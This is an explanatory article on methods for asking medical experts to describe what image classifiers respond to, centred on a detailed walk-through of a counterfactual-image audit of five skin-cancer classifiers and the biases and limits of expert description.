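# Asking experts to describe what an AI system responds to: methods and biases

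## What experts are asked to describe, and why

Expert description is a method for finding out, in words, which properties of an input change an AI system's output. Investigators show specialists, such as dermatologists, radiologists or pathologists, material derived from the system and collect their written descriptions of it. The material is usually a set of images that a second program has altered to change the system's output. Developers can use the descriptions to find faults before release, and auditors can use them to examine systems built by others. Most of the studies come from medical imaging, and some come from research on the internal features of vision and language models.

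### A classifier and a mole

Most of the systems in these studies are classifiers, which take an input and return a score for a label. Given a photograph of a mole, a skin-cancer classifier returns a number between 0 and 1. A higher number means a higher estimated likelihood of malignancy, and a threshold turns the number into "benign" or "malignant". Developers gather thousands of photographs with known diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's weights (the numbers, often millions of them, that it uses to compute a score from the pixel values) until the scores fit the diagnoses. No one writes down the rule that leads from the photograph to the score.

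Anyone who has the file can read an AI system's weights, but the weights do not describe what the system responds to. In general, no single weight stands for "dark" or "hairy". Each weight affects the scores of many different photographs, and its effect depends on the other weights. Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, explain that "black box" means the human brain cannot understand the functions that connect pixels to labels. The system's developers can hardly understand these functions better than anyone else.

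People can alter the photograph and see whether the score changes. An attribute is a nameable property of an input, such as "darker pigmentation" or "hair on the background skin". Let f(x) be the score of photograph x, and let x′ be the same photograph with more of one attribute and nothing else altered. If f(x′) differs from f(x), the model has an input sensitivity to that attribute, at least for that photograph. The direction of the sensitivity is towards "malignant" if f(x′) − f(x) is positive and towards "benign" if it is negative.

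It is hard to change one attribute of an image without altering anything else. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five skin-cancer classifiers. The researchers knew of no technique that could reliably change most of the attributes they had found without disturbing others. They had instead trained a generative model, a program that produces images, to find the alterations that affected a classifier's output. In one example, Scanoma, a smartphone app, scored a photograph of a mole at 0.82 against a threshold of 0.50. The generative model produced two new versions of the photograph, which the app scored at 0.08 and 0.94. Two such versions of one reference image, generated so that the classifier gives them opposite outputs, form a counterfactual pair. In the version that scored 0.08, the mole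 is lighter and more even in colour, and the skin around it has fewer brown spots.

We can infer that darker pigmentation and brown spots push this app towards "malignant" if every difference between the images pushes the score in the intended direction. DeGrave and colleagues trained their generative model to make only changes that do this. They compared the two altered versions with each other, rather than with the original, because any mark the generative model might leave on everything it produces would appear in both.

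A dermatologist who looks at the pair and writes "lighter, more even colour, fewer brown spots around it" has given a free-text description, one in the expert's own words rather than chosen from a fixed list. Free text is useful because a classifier may respond to something that nobody would have thought to list. Often this is a shortcut, an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. For example, *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes earlier work in which surgical ink marks beside benign moles pushed a classifier towards melanoma and sharply raised its false alarms. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" to mean a decision rule based on such an attribute. Such a rule performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under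 harder conditions, such as those of real use.

### What a heat map leaves out

The usual tool for explaining an image classifier is the heat map (or saliency map), an overlay marking the image regions that most influence the output. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) notes that a heat map shows where an important feature is but not what it is, such as its texture, shape or size.

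Suppose the heat map overlaid on the mole photograph is red over the mole. The system could be responding to the mole's darkness, number of colours, border or fine pattern, since all of these occupy the same patch of skin. A pink cast over the whole photograph has no specific location for a heat map to mark. DeGrave and colleagues surmise that heat maps would have missed most of the attributes in their audit for these reasons, though they did not run that comparison attribute by attribute.

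*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is mostly critical of heat maps but accepts that they can reveal which part of an image a classifier ignores. If a map highlights a ruler but not the mole, there is good reason to distrust the classifier. A map that highlights the mole is weaker evidence in the classifier's favor. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that a heat map can overlap a lesion because of image structure or preprocessing, whether or not the model used the lesion as evidence.

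Tests on users also support this. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment in which heat maps helped participants notice some of the features that a network was sensitive to, but gave them very little help in predicting its output on new images, which is close to what an auditor needs to do. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated heat maps the least effective of the explanation techniques they saw, and some could not see how the highlighted regions would be useful for training or decisions.

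### Putting a name to the difference

Experts are asked to describe what an AI system responds to because some features are hard for other people to describe. Any attentive person can report that one mole is darker than another, but describing a mole's pigment network is harder. The network is a mesh of brown lines that many moles show through a dermatoscope, a hand-held magnifier with its own light. Dermatologists call it an "atypical pigment network" when the mesh is irregular, which counts towards a diagnosis of melanoma. The International Dermoscopy Society's 2016 consensus has 31 terms for features of this kind, including five for networks.

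Beginners can learn some of this quickly. In *Trial of novel image-enhancement software to assist medical students*, Farmer, Harrison and colleagues (2026) gave 61 medical students a 50-minute lecture and then asked them whether each image contained an atypical network. On seven standard images of early melanoma, the students averaged 5.05 correct answers, compared with the 3.5 expected from guessing. However, they had been told what to look for, whereas someone writing free text has to think of the term unprompted.

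Kentley and colleagues got better results from users of a phone app, who after a tutorial agreed closely with experts on whether an image showed a network structure of any kind. The median kappa was 0.84 (kappa measures agreement between two raters, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). The word "untrained" in the paper's title could mislead, since half of the 190 users who gave their background were physicians or medical students. The investigators had also merged the 31 fine terms into broad classes because experts agreed poorly on the fine ones.

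Even experienced experts disagree about which features an image shows. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists assessed 200 images. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for atypical pigment network and 0.05, barely above chance, for structureless brown areas. Experience does help. In *Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers*, a study of another skin-imaging method, experienced readers agreed with one another more than novices did on every marker. An expert's term is therefore the best word available for a visual difference, even though experts apply it inconsistently.

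Experts sometimes need non-medical vocabulary to describe what a classifier responds to. One classifier that estimated haemoglobin from photographs of the eye gave lower estimates when eyeliner was thicker. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, think this is probably because more women wear make-up and women tend to have lower haemoglobin. An eye specialist might well ignore eyeliner as irrelevant, which is one reason to have an interdisciplinary panel review the images, as that project did.

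### Four questions about one photograph

A dermatologist who is asked what matters in a photograph of a mole may answer any of four questions: what the photograph shows, what they would use to make a diagnosis, what is true of the disease, or what changes the output of the model being studied. These questions are easy to confuse because their answers are mostly the same when the classifier is good and the melanoma is a textbook case.

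They come apart on less tidy material. Suppose that the photograph shows a dark mole, brown spots and some hair on the surrounding skin, and a pink cast over everything. It also shows a good deal that may leave the score unmoved, such as a fold of skin. For the four attributes, the findings of DeGrave and colleagues give these answers to the remaining questions:

| Attribute | Would a dermatologist use it? | Is it related to melanoma? | Which way does it push the output? |
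|---|---|---|---|
| Darker pigmentation of the mole | Yes, as a warning sign | Yes, though some dark moles are benign | Typically towards malignant; the exception is the classifier ModelDerm on images taken through a dermatoscope |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | No established guideline lists them | Possibly, since they can reflect sun exposure, a risk factor | Depends on the classifier |
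| Hair on the surrounding skin | Not commonly | At most indirectly, as a clue to where on the body the mole is | Typically towards benign in dermatoscope images, sometimes towards malignant in ordinary photographs |
| Pink cast over the whole image | No | Almost certainly not; it comes from lighting or camera settings | Towards benign for the classifier DeepDerm, towards malignant for Scanoma |

Experts are asked for only the last column, which they cannot fill in from medical knowledge. For example, ModelDerm classified one melanoma in the audit as benign, and the counterfactual images suggested that the model would have answered correctly only if the mole had been lighter, with more redness and less hair. A dermatologist reading the original photograph in the ordinary way would probably have named the dark pigment as a reason to suspect cancer. That would have been correct about the patient,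 but the pigment had the opposite effect on the model, helping to push its output towards "benign".

Investigators can avoid this problem by showing the expert a counterfactual pair and asking what differs between the two images. The expert can answer that by looking, but has no way of knowing what the model responds to. The investigators establish the link to the output by checking that the model scores the two images on opposite sides of the threshold, so the expert is responsible only for the description. This works as long as the expert describes differences and does not start giving reasons for a diagnosis.

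Knowledge of the disease is needed again afterwards, when someone has to decide whether an attribute is a shortcut, and this decision can involve speculation. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the audit, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier's training photographs may have included many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why hair would push the classifier towards "malignant", but not the more common finding in dermatoscope images, where hair was associated with "benign".

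### Plausible and faithful descriptions

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. An expert's description of a model can have one without the other. "Scanoma's score rises when the photograph is pinker" is faithful, though it makes little sense as dermatology. "ModelDerm treats dark pigment as a warning sign" is plausible to experts but generally false for dermatoscope images.

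Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model works. The judge would at least have questioned an explanation that sounded odd. The follow-up paper *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that people judge each step of an explanation by how well it fits their prior knowledge, whether or not the model is correct. Plausibility therefore varies with the audience, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also notes, while faithfulness does not.

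Much of the expert validation reported in medical papers measures only plausibility. Clinicians gave 100 heat maps for the chest X-ray model *PulmoX-Net* a mean score of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility, but all 100 came from images the model had classified correctly, where one would expect the maps to look sensible. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, the regions that experts picked out aligned strongly with the heat map in 74.7% of cases. The paper correctly concludes that this agreement indicates the heat map is plausible, but cannot show that it reflects the network's decision process.

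Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, since people who could already tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need one. This is compatible with asking experts for descriptions if the experts only propose the wording and the wording is then tested on the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets the same condition for machine-written descriptions of a language model's internal states. A check must be able to refute the description, so it has to compare what the description predicts with what the model does under intervention.

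Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as yes or no, because every explanation simplifies and will fail on some input. For example, the claim "hair pushes the output towards benign" may hold well enough for dermatoscope images but fail for ordinary photographs. A careful account states which images the claim holds for.

### From remarks on a few images to planned studies

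For a long time, researchers described what models respond to informally. They picked a few images, overlaid heat maps and commented on them themselves, often to confirm that the model attended to the correct place. DeGrave and colleagues criticise such work for using too few images, leaving room for bias, involving no experts and covering a single setting. In their own study, two dermatologists independently annotated thousands of counterfactual images in random order. The investigators blinded them by withholding information that could steer their answers. The study appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and later that year in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, with a commentary by Lang, Traynis and Liu, *Explaining counterfactual images* (2023). Lang and colleagues published their panel method within weeks of the preprint. They also planned their procedure, but their experts discussed the images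 together and worked towards consensus, so the experts' opinions were not independent.

Some 2026 papers still use only a few examples or postpone evaluation by clinicians. *TrustNet*, a stroke-detection paper from February, interprets heat maps for six images. *DVM-SLC*, a skin-lesion paper from August, bases its dermatologist review on one case for each of 11 diagnoses. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* presents a new way to make counterfactual images and leaves to future work whether clinicians find them useful for auditing.

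## A full study worked through: two dermatologists and five skin-cancer classifiers

The audit by DeGrave and colleagues is a good model of the method because their preprint describes every step, from obtaining the classifiers to testing one of the findings. The study's detailed counts come from the preprint. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), reports the same five classifiers, two kinds of image and main findings in its abstract. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), revises the preprint's text, keeps its counts and adds several checks.

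The team first tried three heat-map techniques. In the published examples, the heat maps showed only that the classifier may focus on the mole, and even that depended on the technique. Counterfactual images of the same photographs pointed to darker pigment, redness and more colours. Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, acknowledges in the Allen School's news article *More than skin deep* (2024) that heat maps are good enough for many purposes, though not for dermatology.

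### Five classifiers and two sets of images

The researchers wanted both academic and commercial classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier whose developers had claimed dermatologist-level performance. ModelDerm 2018 is also academic, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps for the general public. Roxana Daneshjou told Stanford HAI that such apps concern her because consumers do not know what they are getting. The fifth classifier, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition. That entry combined 90 networks, and the researchers retrained three to keep the computation manageable.

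An auditor needs a classifier's weights for this method, because training the generator involves calculating how a small change in each pixel would change the score. The researchers got the two apps' weights by unpacking their Android installation files. Some other developers refused to share theirs, including ModelDerm's, who had commercial plans for the latest version. The audit therefore covers only classifiers whose weights the team could obtain, which are not always the ones that patients now use.

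The team rebuilt the classifiers in one software environment and compared three of the rebuilt versions with the originals on 1,000 images. The scores correlated at 0.99 for Scanoma and 0.96 for ModelDerm, and the SSCD network matched exactly. Without this check, the dermatologists might have described faults that the original classifiers didn't have.

The photographs came from two public collections. ISIC supplied 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, nearly all of light skin. Fitzpatrick17k supplied 889 ordinary photographs from online dermatology atlases, with more varied skin tones but less reliable diagnoses. Unreliable diagnoses matter less here than in a test of accuracy, because the researchers were studying what changed a classifier's score, not whether the score was correct. They kept only images of melanomas and of benign conditions that resemble them, such as moles and seborrheic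 keratoses (wart-like growths).

They ran every classifier on both kinds of image, even when its developers had trained it on only one. They also measured accuracy on a third collection, 282 photographs from Stanford clinics that none of the developers could have used for training. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on it.

### A generator for each classifier

DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generative models, one for each combination of classifier and image set. Training each one took between a week and a month on a single graphics card. The team started from an existing technique, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, in which a generator G takes a photograph x and a target c and returns an altered photograph G(x, c). The target is one of ten equal bands of the classifier's score, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. They also trained a second network, the discriminator, to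 tell altered photographs from real ones.

Training adjusts the generator to make the following sum as small as possible:

L = L_GAN + 3·L_rec + L_f

The term L_f is large when the classifier's score for the altered photograph misses the target, and L_GAN is large when the discriminator can tell that the photograph is fake. L_rec, the reconstruction term, keeps the generator's output close to the original photograph. It penalizes the generator for changing a photograph that already has the target score, and for failing to recover the original when given its own altered version with the original score as the target.

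The researchers chose the weight of 3 on L_rec by eye. The published technique used 100, which made the changes hard to see, so they lowered the weight until the differences became obvious. They also set the target scores near the ends of the scale, at 0.05 and 0.95. The size of the difference between the two images in a pair therefore depends on these settings as well as on the classifier, so an auditor can't infer strong sensitivity from a large difference.

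Their most important change was to the discriminator. In the original technique, it compared altered photographs with real ones that had received a similar score. Suppose high-scoring photographs often contain a ruler, but rulers don't affect the classifier's score. A generator trained to produce high-scoring images would still be rewarded for adding a ruler, because the result would look more like the real high-scoring photographs. A dermatologist would then report the ruler, and the audit would wrongly list it as something the classifier responds to. DeGrave and colleagues had their discriminator compare altered photographs with real photographs of every score. This still trains the generator to make realistic images, but doesn't reward it for copying features that merely accompany a high score.

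They tested this change with a red dot. They trained a classifier on images without the dot, so that the classifier was unlikely to depend on it, and then added the dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. With the original discriminator, the generator altered the dot along with the rest of the image, but with the new one it left the dot unchanged. The result supports the change, although a dot in the corner is easy to leave unchanged. Hair, redness and skin tone are harder to separate from the rest of the photograph, and a generator may be unable to change one of them without affecting another. The method discourages irrelevant changes but doesn't guarantee that every pair is free of them.

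The team also replaced the generator's internal design, which lost fine hairs and sometimes added stray lines. The new design, similar to that of the image-conversion program CycleGAN, kept the hairs. Hair later turned out to be one of the attributes that influenced several classifiers.

### From altered images to 192 photographs

Before the dermatologists described anything, the researchers screened the pairs. The two images in a pair had to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. Two board-certified dermatologists then independently checked the images for visible artefacts, such as marks resembling water droplets, and an image was excluded if either of them rejected it.

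The study kept a reference photograph only if its altered versions passed these checks for all five classifiers. It used all 92 ordinary photographs that met this condition, along with 100 dermatoscope images to give a similar number. Using the same photographs for every classifier means that a difference between two classifiers cannot come from one having been shown patients with more hair. However, the sample is limited to photographs that every generator could alter cleanly, because a photograph spoiled by one generator was dropped for all five classifiers.

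Even after the screening, one or the other dermatologist marked about 4% of the images in the main task as impossible to assess because of artefacts, and the team dropped these as well.

### Twenty pairs in half an hour

Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, worked separately in a web browser. Each screen showed one counterfactual pair, with the images labelled A and B. The software randomised which side the "malignant" version appeared on and shuffled the pairs from all five classifiers together, so neither dermatologist knew which classifier had scored a pair or which image it had scored higher.

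The dermatologist first chose which image, A or B, looked more likely to be a melanoma. They then listed every attribute that differed and marked how it differed: present only in A, stronger in A, stronger in B, present only in B, or simply different. The form had separate spaces for the lesion, the background skin and anything else, as a reminder to look beyond the lesion. Asking for the diagnosis first could bias the list, because the dermatologist may note the differences that support it and pass over the others.

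For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist typed attributes as free text. The team then pooled the terms and grouped them with the dermatologists' help. For example, "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" both became "prominence of skin grooves". For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could pick these attributes from a menu, which was faster and more uniform, or type a new one if nothing fitted. Most of the data come from this menu stage, when picking a listed attribute took less effort than typing a new one.

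The preprint gives the working speed as twenty pairs in about 30 minutes. The total labour follows by arithmetic:

- 192 photographs × 5 classifiers = 960 pairs
- 960 pairs × 2 dermatologists = 1,920 annotations
- 960 pairs ÷ 20 = 48 sets, which at half an hour each is about 24 hours per dermatologist

That is a minute and a half per pair, or three working days for each expert. This estimate excludes screening for artefacts and grouping the terms. The "thousands" of images the researchers mention are the 1,920 in these 960 pairs. A developer or a regulator can afford an audit on this scale, and the computing may well take longer than the medical work.

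The thesis lists every attribute that the dermatologists noted at least once, 45 for dermatoscope images and 67 for ordinary photographs. Most are standard dermatological terms, but the lists also include "blurriness", "darker shadow" and "removal of anatomical features", which few people would have put on a questionnaire about melanoma.

### What moved the scores

The researchers counted how often the dermatologists noted each attribute. They assigned an attribute a direction, "benign" or "malignant", if it was stronger in the images on that side more than twice as often as in the images on the other.

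Darker pigmentation of the lesion ranked first for every classifier and both kinds of image. The dermatologists noted it in most pairs, usually in the "malignant" image. More colours also typically pushed the scores towards "malignant". Atypical pigment networks had the same effect for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermatoscope images, as did a blue-white veil (blue pigment under a whitish film), most prominently for SIIM-ISIC. These are all recognised warning signs, so finding them is somewhat reassuring.

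The findings on background skin were more varied. DeGrave's thesis lists the ten attributes that the dermatologists noted most often for each classifier on dermatoscope images. The table shows only the attributes from those lists that concern the background.

| Classifier | Images used to train it | Background attributes among its ten most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Both kinds | Pinker skin, small visible blood vessels, brown spots, redness |
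| ModelDerm | Ordinary photographs only | Skin grooves, hair, pinker skin |
| Scanoma | Not published | Skin grooves, pinker skin, net-like texture, small visible blood vessels, brown spots |
| SSCD | Not published | Pinker skin, brown spots |
| SIIM-ISIC | Dermatoscope images only | Pinker skin, redness, hair, darker skin |

Pinker skin appears in every row, though the direction of its effect depends on the classifier. The dermatologists noted it most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs. They distinguished it from redness of the skin itself because the pink tint often covered the whole image evenly, as a change in lighting would. In ordinary photographs, SIIM-ISIC also responded to darker images and cooler colours. DeGrave told the Allen School that these associations are spurious and that nobody would want them to influence a clinical decision.

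More textured skin around a lesion made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to classify it as benign. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as a melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like texture. Its other published false alarm was more understandable, because the lesion had dark pigment and an atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team would have biopsied it too.

Brown spots around the lesion are harder to call a fault, even though no diagnostic guideline lists them. DeGrave's thesis cites a later study with evidence that sun damage is more common around melanomas than benign moles. A classifier that uses brown spots may be using a real, if weak, sign of disease. A judgment that an attribute is a shortcut can therefore become outdated as medical knowledge changes.

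ModelDerm differed from the other four classifiers, and the dermatologists' answers to the opening question support the finding that its response to dark pigment was reversed on dermatoscope images. Their kappa with ModelDerm was negative, meaning that they tended to pick one image of the pair as the more likely melanoma while ModelDerm gave the higher score to the other. The most likely explanation is that the developers had trained ModelDerm only on ordinary photographs. It also had the lowest accuracy of the five on dermatoscope images.

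This result also illustrates why blinding is useful. If the dermatologists had known which image ModelDerm scored as malignant, they might have searched it for warning signs and found some. Instead, they recorded only that A was darker than B, and the researchers discovered the reversed direction when they matched the answers to the scores.

The dermatologists generally agreed with the other classifiers on which image looked malignant. They agreed most with Scanoma, although other classifiers in the audit were more accurate. Such agreement indicates that a classifier responds to features dermatologists recognize, and that those features make an image look more or less malignant to it as they would to a dermatologist. It is a poor guide to how well the classifier detects cancer.

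DeGrave later compared the two dermatologists' results. The dermatologists usually agreed on which attributes mattered and in which direction, but they differed in how often they noted each one, so the 42% for pinker skin is a rough figure. He concludes that the frequencies allow approximate comparisons, but that fine comparisons of how strongly an attribute acts are probably meaningless. Frequency also depends on how many photographs have the attribute, how well the generator draws it, and how likely a dermatologist is to notice it.

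### The colour test

All these findings depend on the generators and on the judgement of two dermatologists. The researchers therefore wanted to change one attribute directly and measure the effect on the scores. They chose colour because a program can shift every pixel of a photograph by a chosen amount.

The researchers converted all 20,260 dermatoscope images to CIELUV, a standard colour system that separates lightness from tint. They shifted the tint by a fixed amount in different directions around the colour circle, converted the images back and recorded the average change in each classifier's score. The shift was visible but small enough to plausibly come from a camera setting.

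The results matched what the dermatologists had described. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's. The largest average change was DeepDerm's drop of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move many borderline cases across a threshold. In his thesis, DeGrave repeated the test with two other methods of shifting colour and got consistent results.

This test is good evidence for pinkness. It involved neither the generators nor the dermatologists, it used about 200 times as many dermatoscope images as the dermatologists had worked from, and it could have come out the other way. It also supports reading "pinker skin" as an effect of lighting or colour balance. But the preprint overstates the result by treating it as validation of the attributes in general. Only one attribute out of dozens passed a direct test, on one of the two kinds of image, and a generator can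 change that attribute fairly cleanly. The evidence for hair, skin grooves and pigment networks still comes only from the counterfactual pairs.

DeGrave also tried to test brightness on the ordinary photographs, using three ways of making an image lighter or darker, but the conclusions varied considerably with the method. So for some attributes, even a direct test requires deciding exactly what the attribute is.

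### The evaluators were also authors

The two dermatologists who analysed the images appear to have been among the study's own authors, though the wording in the methods section, "we asked two board-certified dermatologists", might suggest outsiders. The preprint's statement of contributions credits only Zhuo Ran Cai and Roxana Daneshjou, both authors, with analysing the counterfactual images. Daneshjou also helped to conceive the study and supervised it.

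The two evaluators knew what the study was for. They knew that every pair had changed some classifier's output, since the preprint describes no sham pairs (control pairs whose differences don't change the output). They could also guess which findings would be interesting. A dermatologist who expects classifiers to respond to lighting will probably notice a pink tint more readily than one who has never thought about it. The two evaluators also agreed on how to group the free-text terms, so their view of what counts as one attribute shaped the codebook.

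Blinding limits the bias from priming. An evaluator primed to notice pinkness would report it more often in pairs from every classifier. Priming could not easily make pinkness appear to push DeepDerm towards "benign" and Scanoma towards "malignant", unless the generators left a recognisable style that revealed which classifier a pair came from. The directions and the contrasts between classifiers are therefore more reliable than the frequencies, and the colour test is more reliable still.

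Using authors as the experts is practical because they understand the task and are willing to spend 24 hours on it. But repeating the task with two outside dermatologists would have taken little time compared with the months of computing, and it would have shown how much of the list of attributes depended on who was looking.

### Limits that the researchers state

DeGrave and colleagues let the evaluators enter any attribute they could notice and describe. They accept that human bias may still have kept the evaluators from noticing patterns peculiar to AI systems. The thesis supports this concern with the example of classifiers that can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Ophthalmologists find this difficult, and attempts to explain how the classifiers do it have accounted for only part of their success. If a skin-cancer classifier uses something similar, a dermatologist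 could look at it and not record it, and examining more pairs would not help.

Darker background skin is the clearest example of an attribute that the audit found but could not interpret. It was the second most frequent attribute overall in the ordinary photographs, and it was consistently associated with the "malignant" image. SIIM-ISIC, whose training images were all of light skin, showed it most. The generators can mix attributes with different physical causes, so the darkening could reflect a darker skin tone, poor lighting or a camera setting. If it reflects skin tone, the classifier may give higher scores to people with dark skin. If it reflects lighting, they may still be worse off, because manufacturers have often tuned cameras to render light skin well. The researchers find both possibilities concerning and could not separate them, though they tried to with the brightness test.

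The findings also hold only for photographs like those in the two collections. An attribute that is rare there, such as an adhesive patch or a suture, was unlikely to appear in the pairs, even if a classifier responds strongly to it. This gap matters for apps, whose users may photograph a mole next to a plaster or a bra strap.

DeGrave describes further limits in the thesis. Generators of this design may struggle with large changes in shape, so the audit may have under-reported lesion size, an attribute that dermatologists care about. The method cannot reveal interactions between attributes, such as whether hair matters only when the mole is pale. Experts with different training might have noticed other attributes. A dermoscopy specialist, for example, may concentrate on the traditional patterns. Another pair of experts might also have grouped the same remarks into narrower or broader categories.

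### What later studies have taken from it

In the commentary that accompanied the journal article, Lang and colleagues highlighted the physicians' role, which is to identify medically meaningful features in the generated images. Some later researchers have used altered images without involving physicians.

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite the audit as evidence that classifiers use background skin and colour balance, and ask how anyone would know that such an explanation is correct. They built a generator with seven settings, one for each structure on a standard melanoma checklist, and turned up one setting at a time. A network trained on expert labels then measured what had changed in the image, replacing free-text descriptions. This method cannot discover an unlisted attribute such as a pink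 tint, but it let them test their own audit on classifiers they had deliberately trained to detect one known structure.

Their first attempt failed by a criterion they had set in advance, because images rich in one structure also differed in others. After they matched the training images on the other structures, the audit identified the correct structure in all 16 control classifiers. They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, which contain no real information about melanoma, and found that even these classifiers gave statistically significant responses. The red dot was the 2023 audit's only control of this kind, so the audit gives no estimate of how many attributes two dermatologists would list for a classifier that had learned nothing.

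The new study supports the main finding about the lesion itself. Turning up the pigmentation setting raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers the researchers trained on one collection and all 6 they trained on another. The rise was about four times as large as in classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses. But the setting also strengthened the blue-white veil, even more than it strengthened pigmentation. A similar overlap in the 2023 generators would have led a dermatologist to report two attributes when the classifier used only one. The checklist's pigmentation item also doesn't mean quite the same as "darker."

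Researchers also disagree about whether the altered images should look real. DeGrave and colleagues required realism so that medical experts could interpret the differences. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues that an audit doesn't need clinical plausibility, because its purpose is to understand the classifier and not the disease. Its method takes image content that was enough to produce a "diseased" output in one picture and inserts it into a healthy one. This probes the classifier more directly and can expose sensitivities that realistic images would not reveal. But someone still has to describe the difference, and a dermatologist can describe a mole that has grown darker more easily than a patch of another person's skin pasted onto an arm. If the audit relies on expert description, realism mainly helps the expert, and it prevents the generator from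 producing stranger images to which the classifier might also respond.

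## Choosing the material, the experts and the questions

DeGrave and colleagues showed dermatologists pairs of images in which everything a classifier responded to could change at once. Investigators can instead vary one attribute at a time, show real images that a model scores very highly, or show heat maps. The choice of material limits what an expert's description can establish about the model and affects which mistakes the expert is likely to make.

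### What each kind of material can support

| Material | What the expert sees | What an accurate description supports |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pair | Two altered versions of one image, with opposite outputs | The differences, taken together, change the output |
| One attribute varied | One image, with a single setting of the generator turned up and down | This change alone moves the output, by a measured amount |
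| Real images with the highest scores | Several unaltered images, usually of different patients | Images with this property tend to score highly, though adding the property to another image might do nothing |
| Heat map | One image with a coloured overlay | Something in this region influences the output |

Heat maps give an expert the least to describe. A dermatologist who sees red along the edge of a mole will probably write "irregular border", even if the classifier responded to something else there. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by Oran Lang and others at Google, introduced an image generator called StylEx. It points out that a heat map does not show how an area would have to change to alter the classifier's output. The expert has to supply that part and will tend to draw on medical training.

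### Counterfactual pairs and the marks of the generator

An expert's description of a counterfactual pair supports a causal claim about the model, but only about all the differences together. Suppose a dermatologist lists darker pigment, more hair and a pink cast. All three may have changed the score, or perhaps only the pigment did and the generator changed the hair and added the pink cast along with it. An expert cannot tell which happened by looking at the images.

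The generator may also leave its own marks on the images. Some newer studies use a diffusion model, a generator that starts from a noisy image and removes the noise step by step. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used one to alter photographs of the retina for a classifier that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. They added noise to each photograph, stopping halfway to pure noise, and the diffusion model then removed it. At each step, the model pulled the image towards a realistic retina, the gradients of a classifier (the pixel changes that would most alter its score) pulled it towards "healthy" or "diseased", and a penalty kept it close to the original.

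The generated images looked real enough that six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, asked to pick the generated one from sets of three photographs, succeeded 36.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Ophthalmologists spotted images made by an older method 90.4% of the time. In earlier work, that method had made diseased retinas "healthy" by covering the lesions with artificial-looking blood vessels. An expert who saw such a pair might report that extra vessels push the output towards "healthy", even though the classifier may have responded only to the loss of the lesions.

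Participants spotted the "healthy" diffusion images more easily than the "diseased" ones. Ilanchezian and colleagues think this may be because the diffusion model smooths the retina as it removes lesions. An expert could easily mistake this smoothness for something the classifier responds to. Comparing two altered images with each other, as DeGrave and colleagues did, does not help here, because only the "healthy" image has the smoothness.

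The penalty also affects what the expert sees. With a strong penalty, the generator left traces of lesions in some of the "healthy" images, while with a weak one it removed the lesions completely but also changed the blood vessels. Investigators could show experts some pairs made at each strength and distrust any attribute experts report only when the penalty is weak.

The pictures may also partly reflect a different classifier. The gradients of the team's ordinary classifier were often too weak to produce a visible change, so the team trained a second classifier to resist tiny alterations designed to fool it. The gradients of such a classifier correspond better to features that people can see. The second classifier was also less accurate. Averaged over healthy and diseased eyes, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary one. The team combined the gradients of the two,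 keeping the result close to the ordinary classifier's. Combining them is harmless if the images are for teaching, one of the uses that the paper proposes, but in an audit a visible lesion could be there because of the second classifier. It is necessary to check that the audited classifier scores the two images differently, but this does not show which of the changes it responded to.

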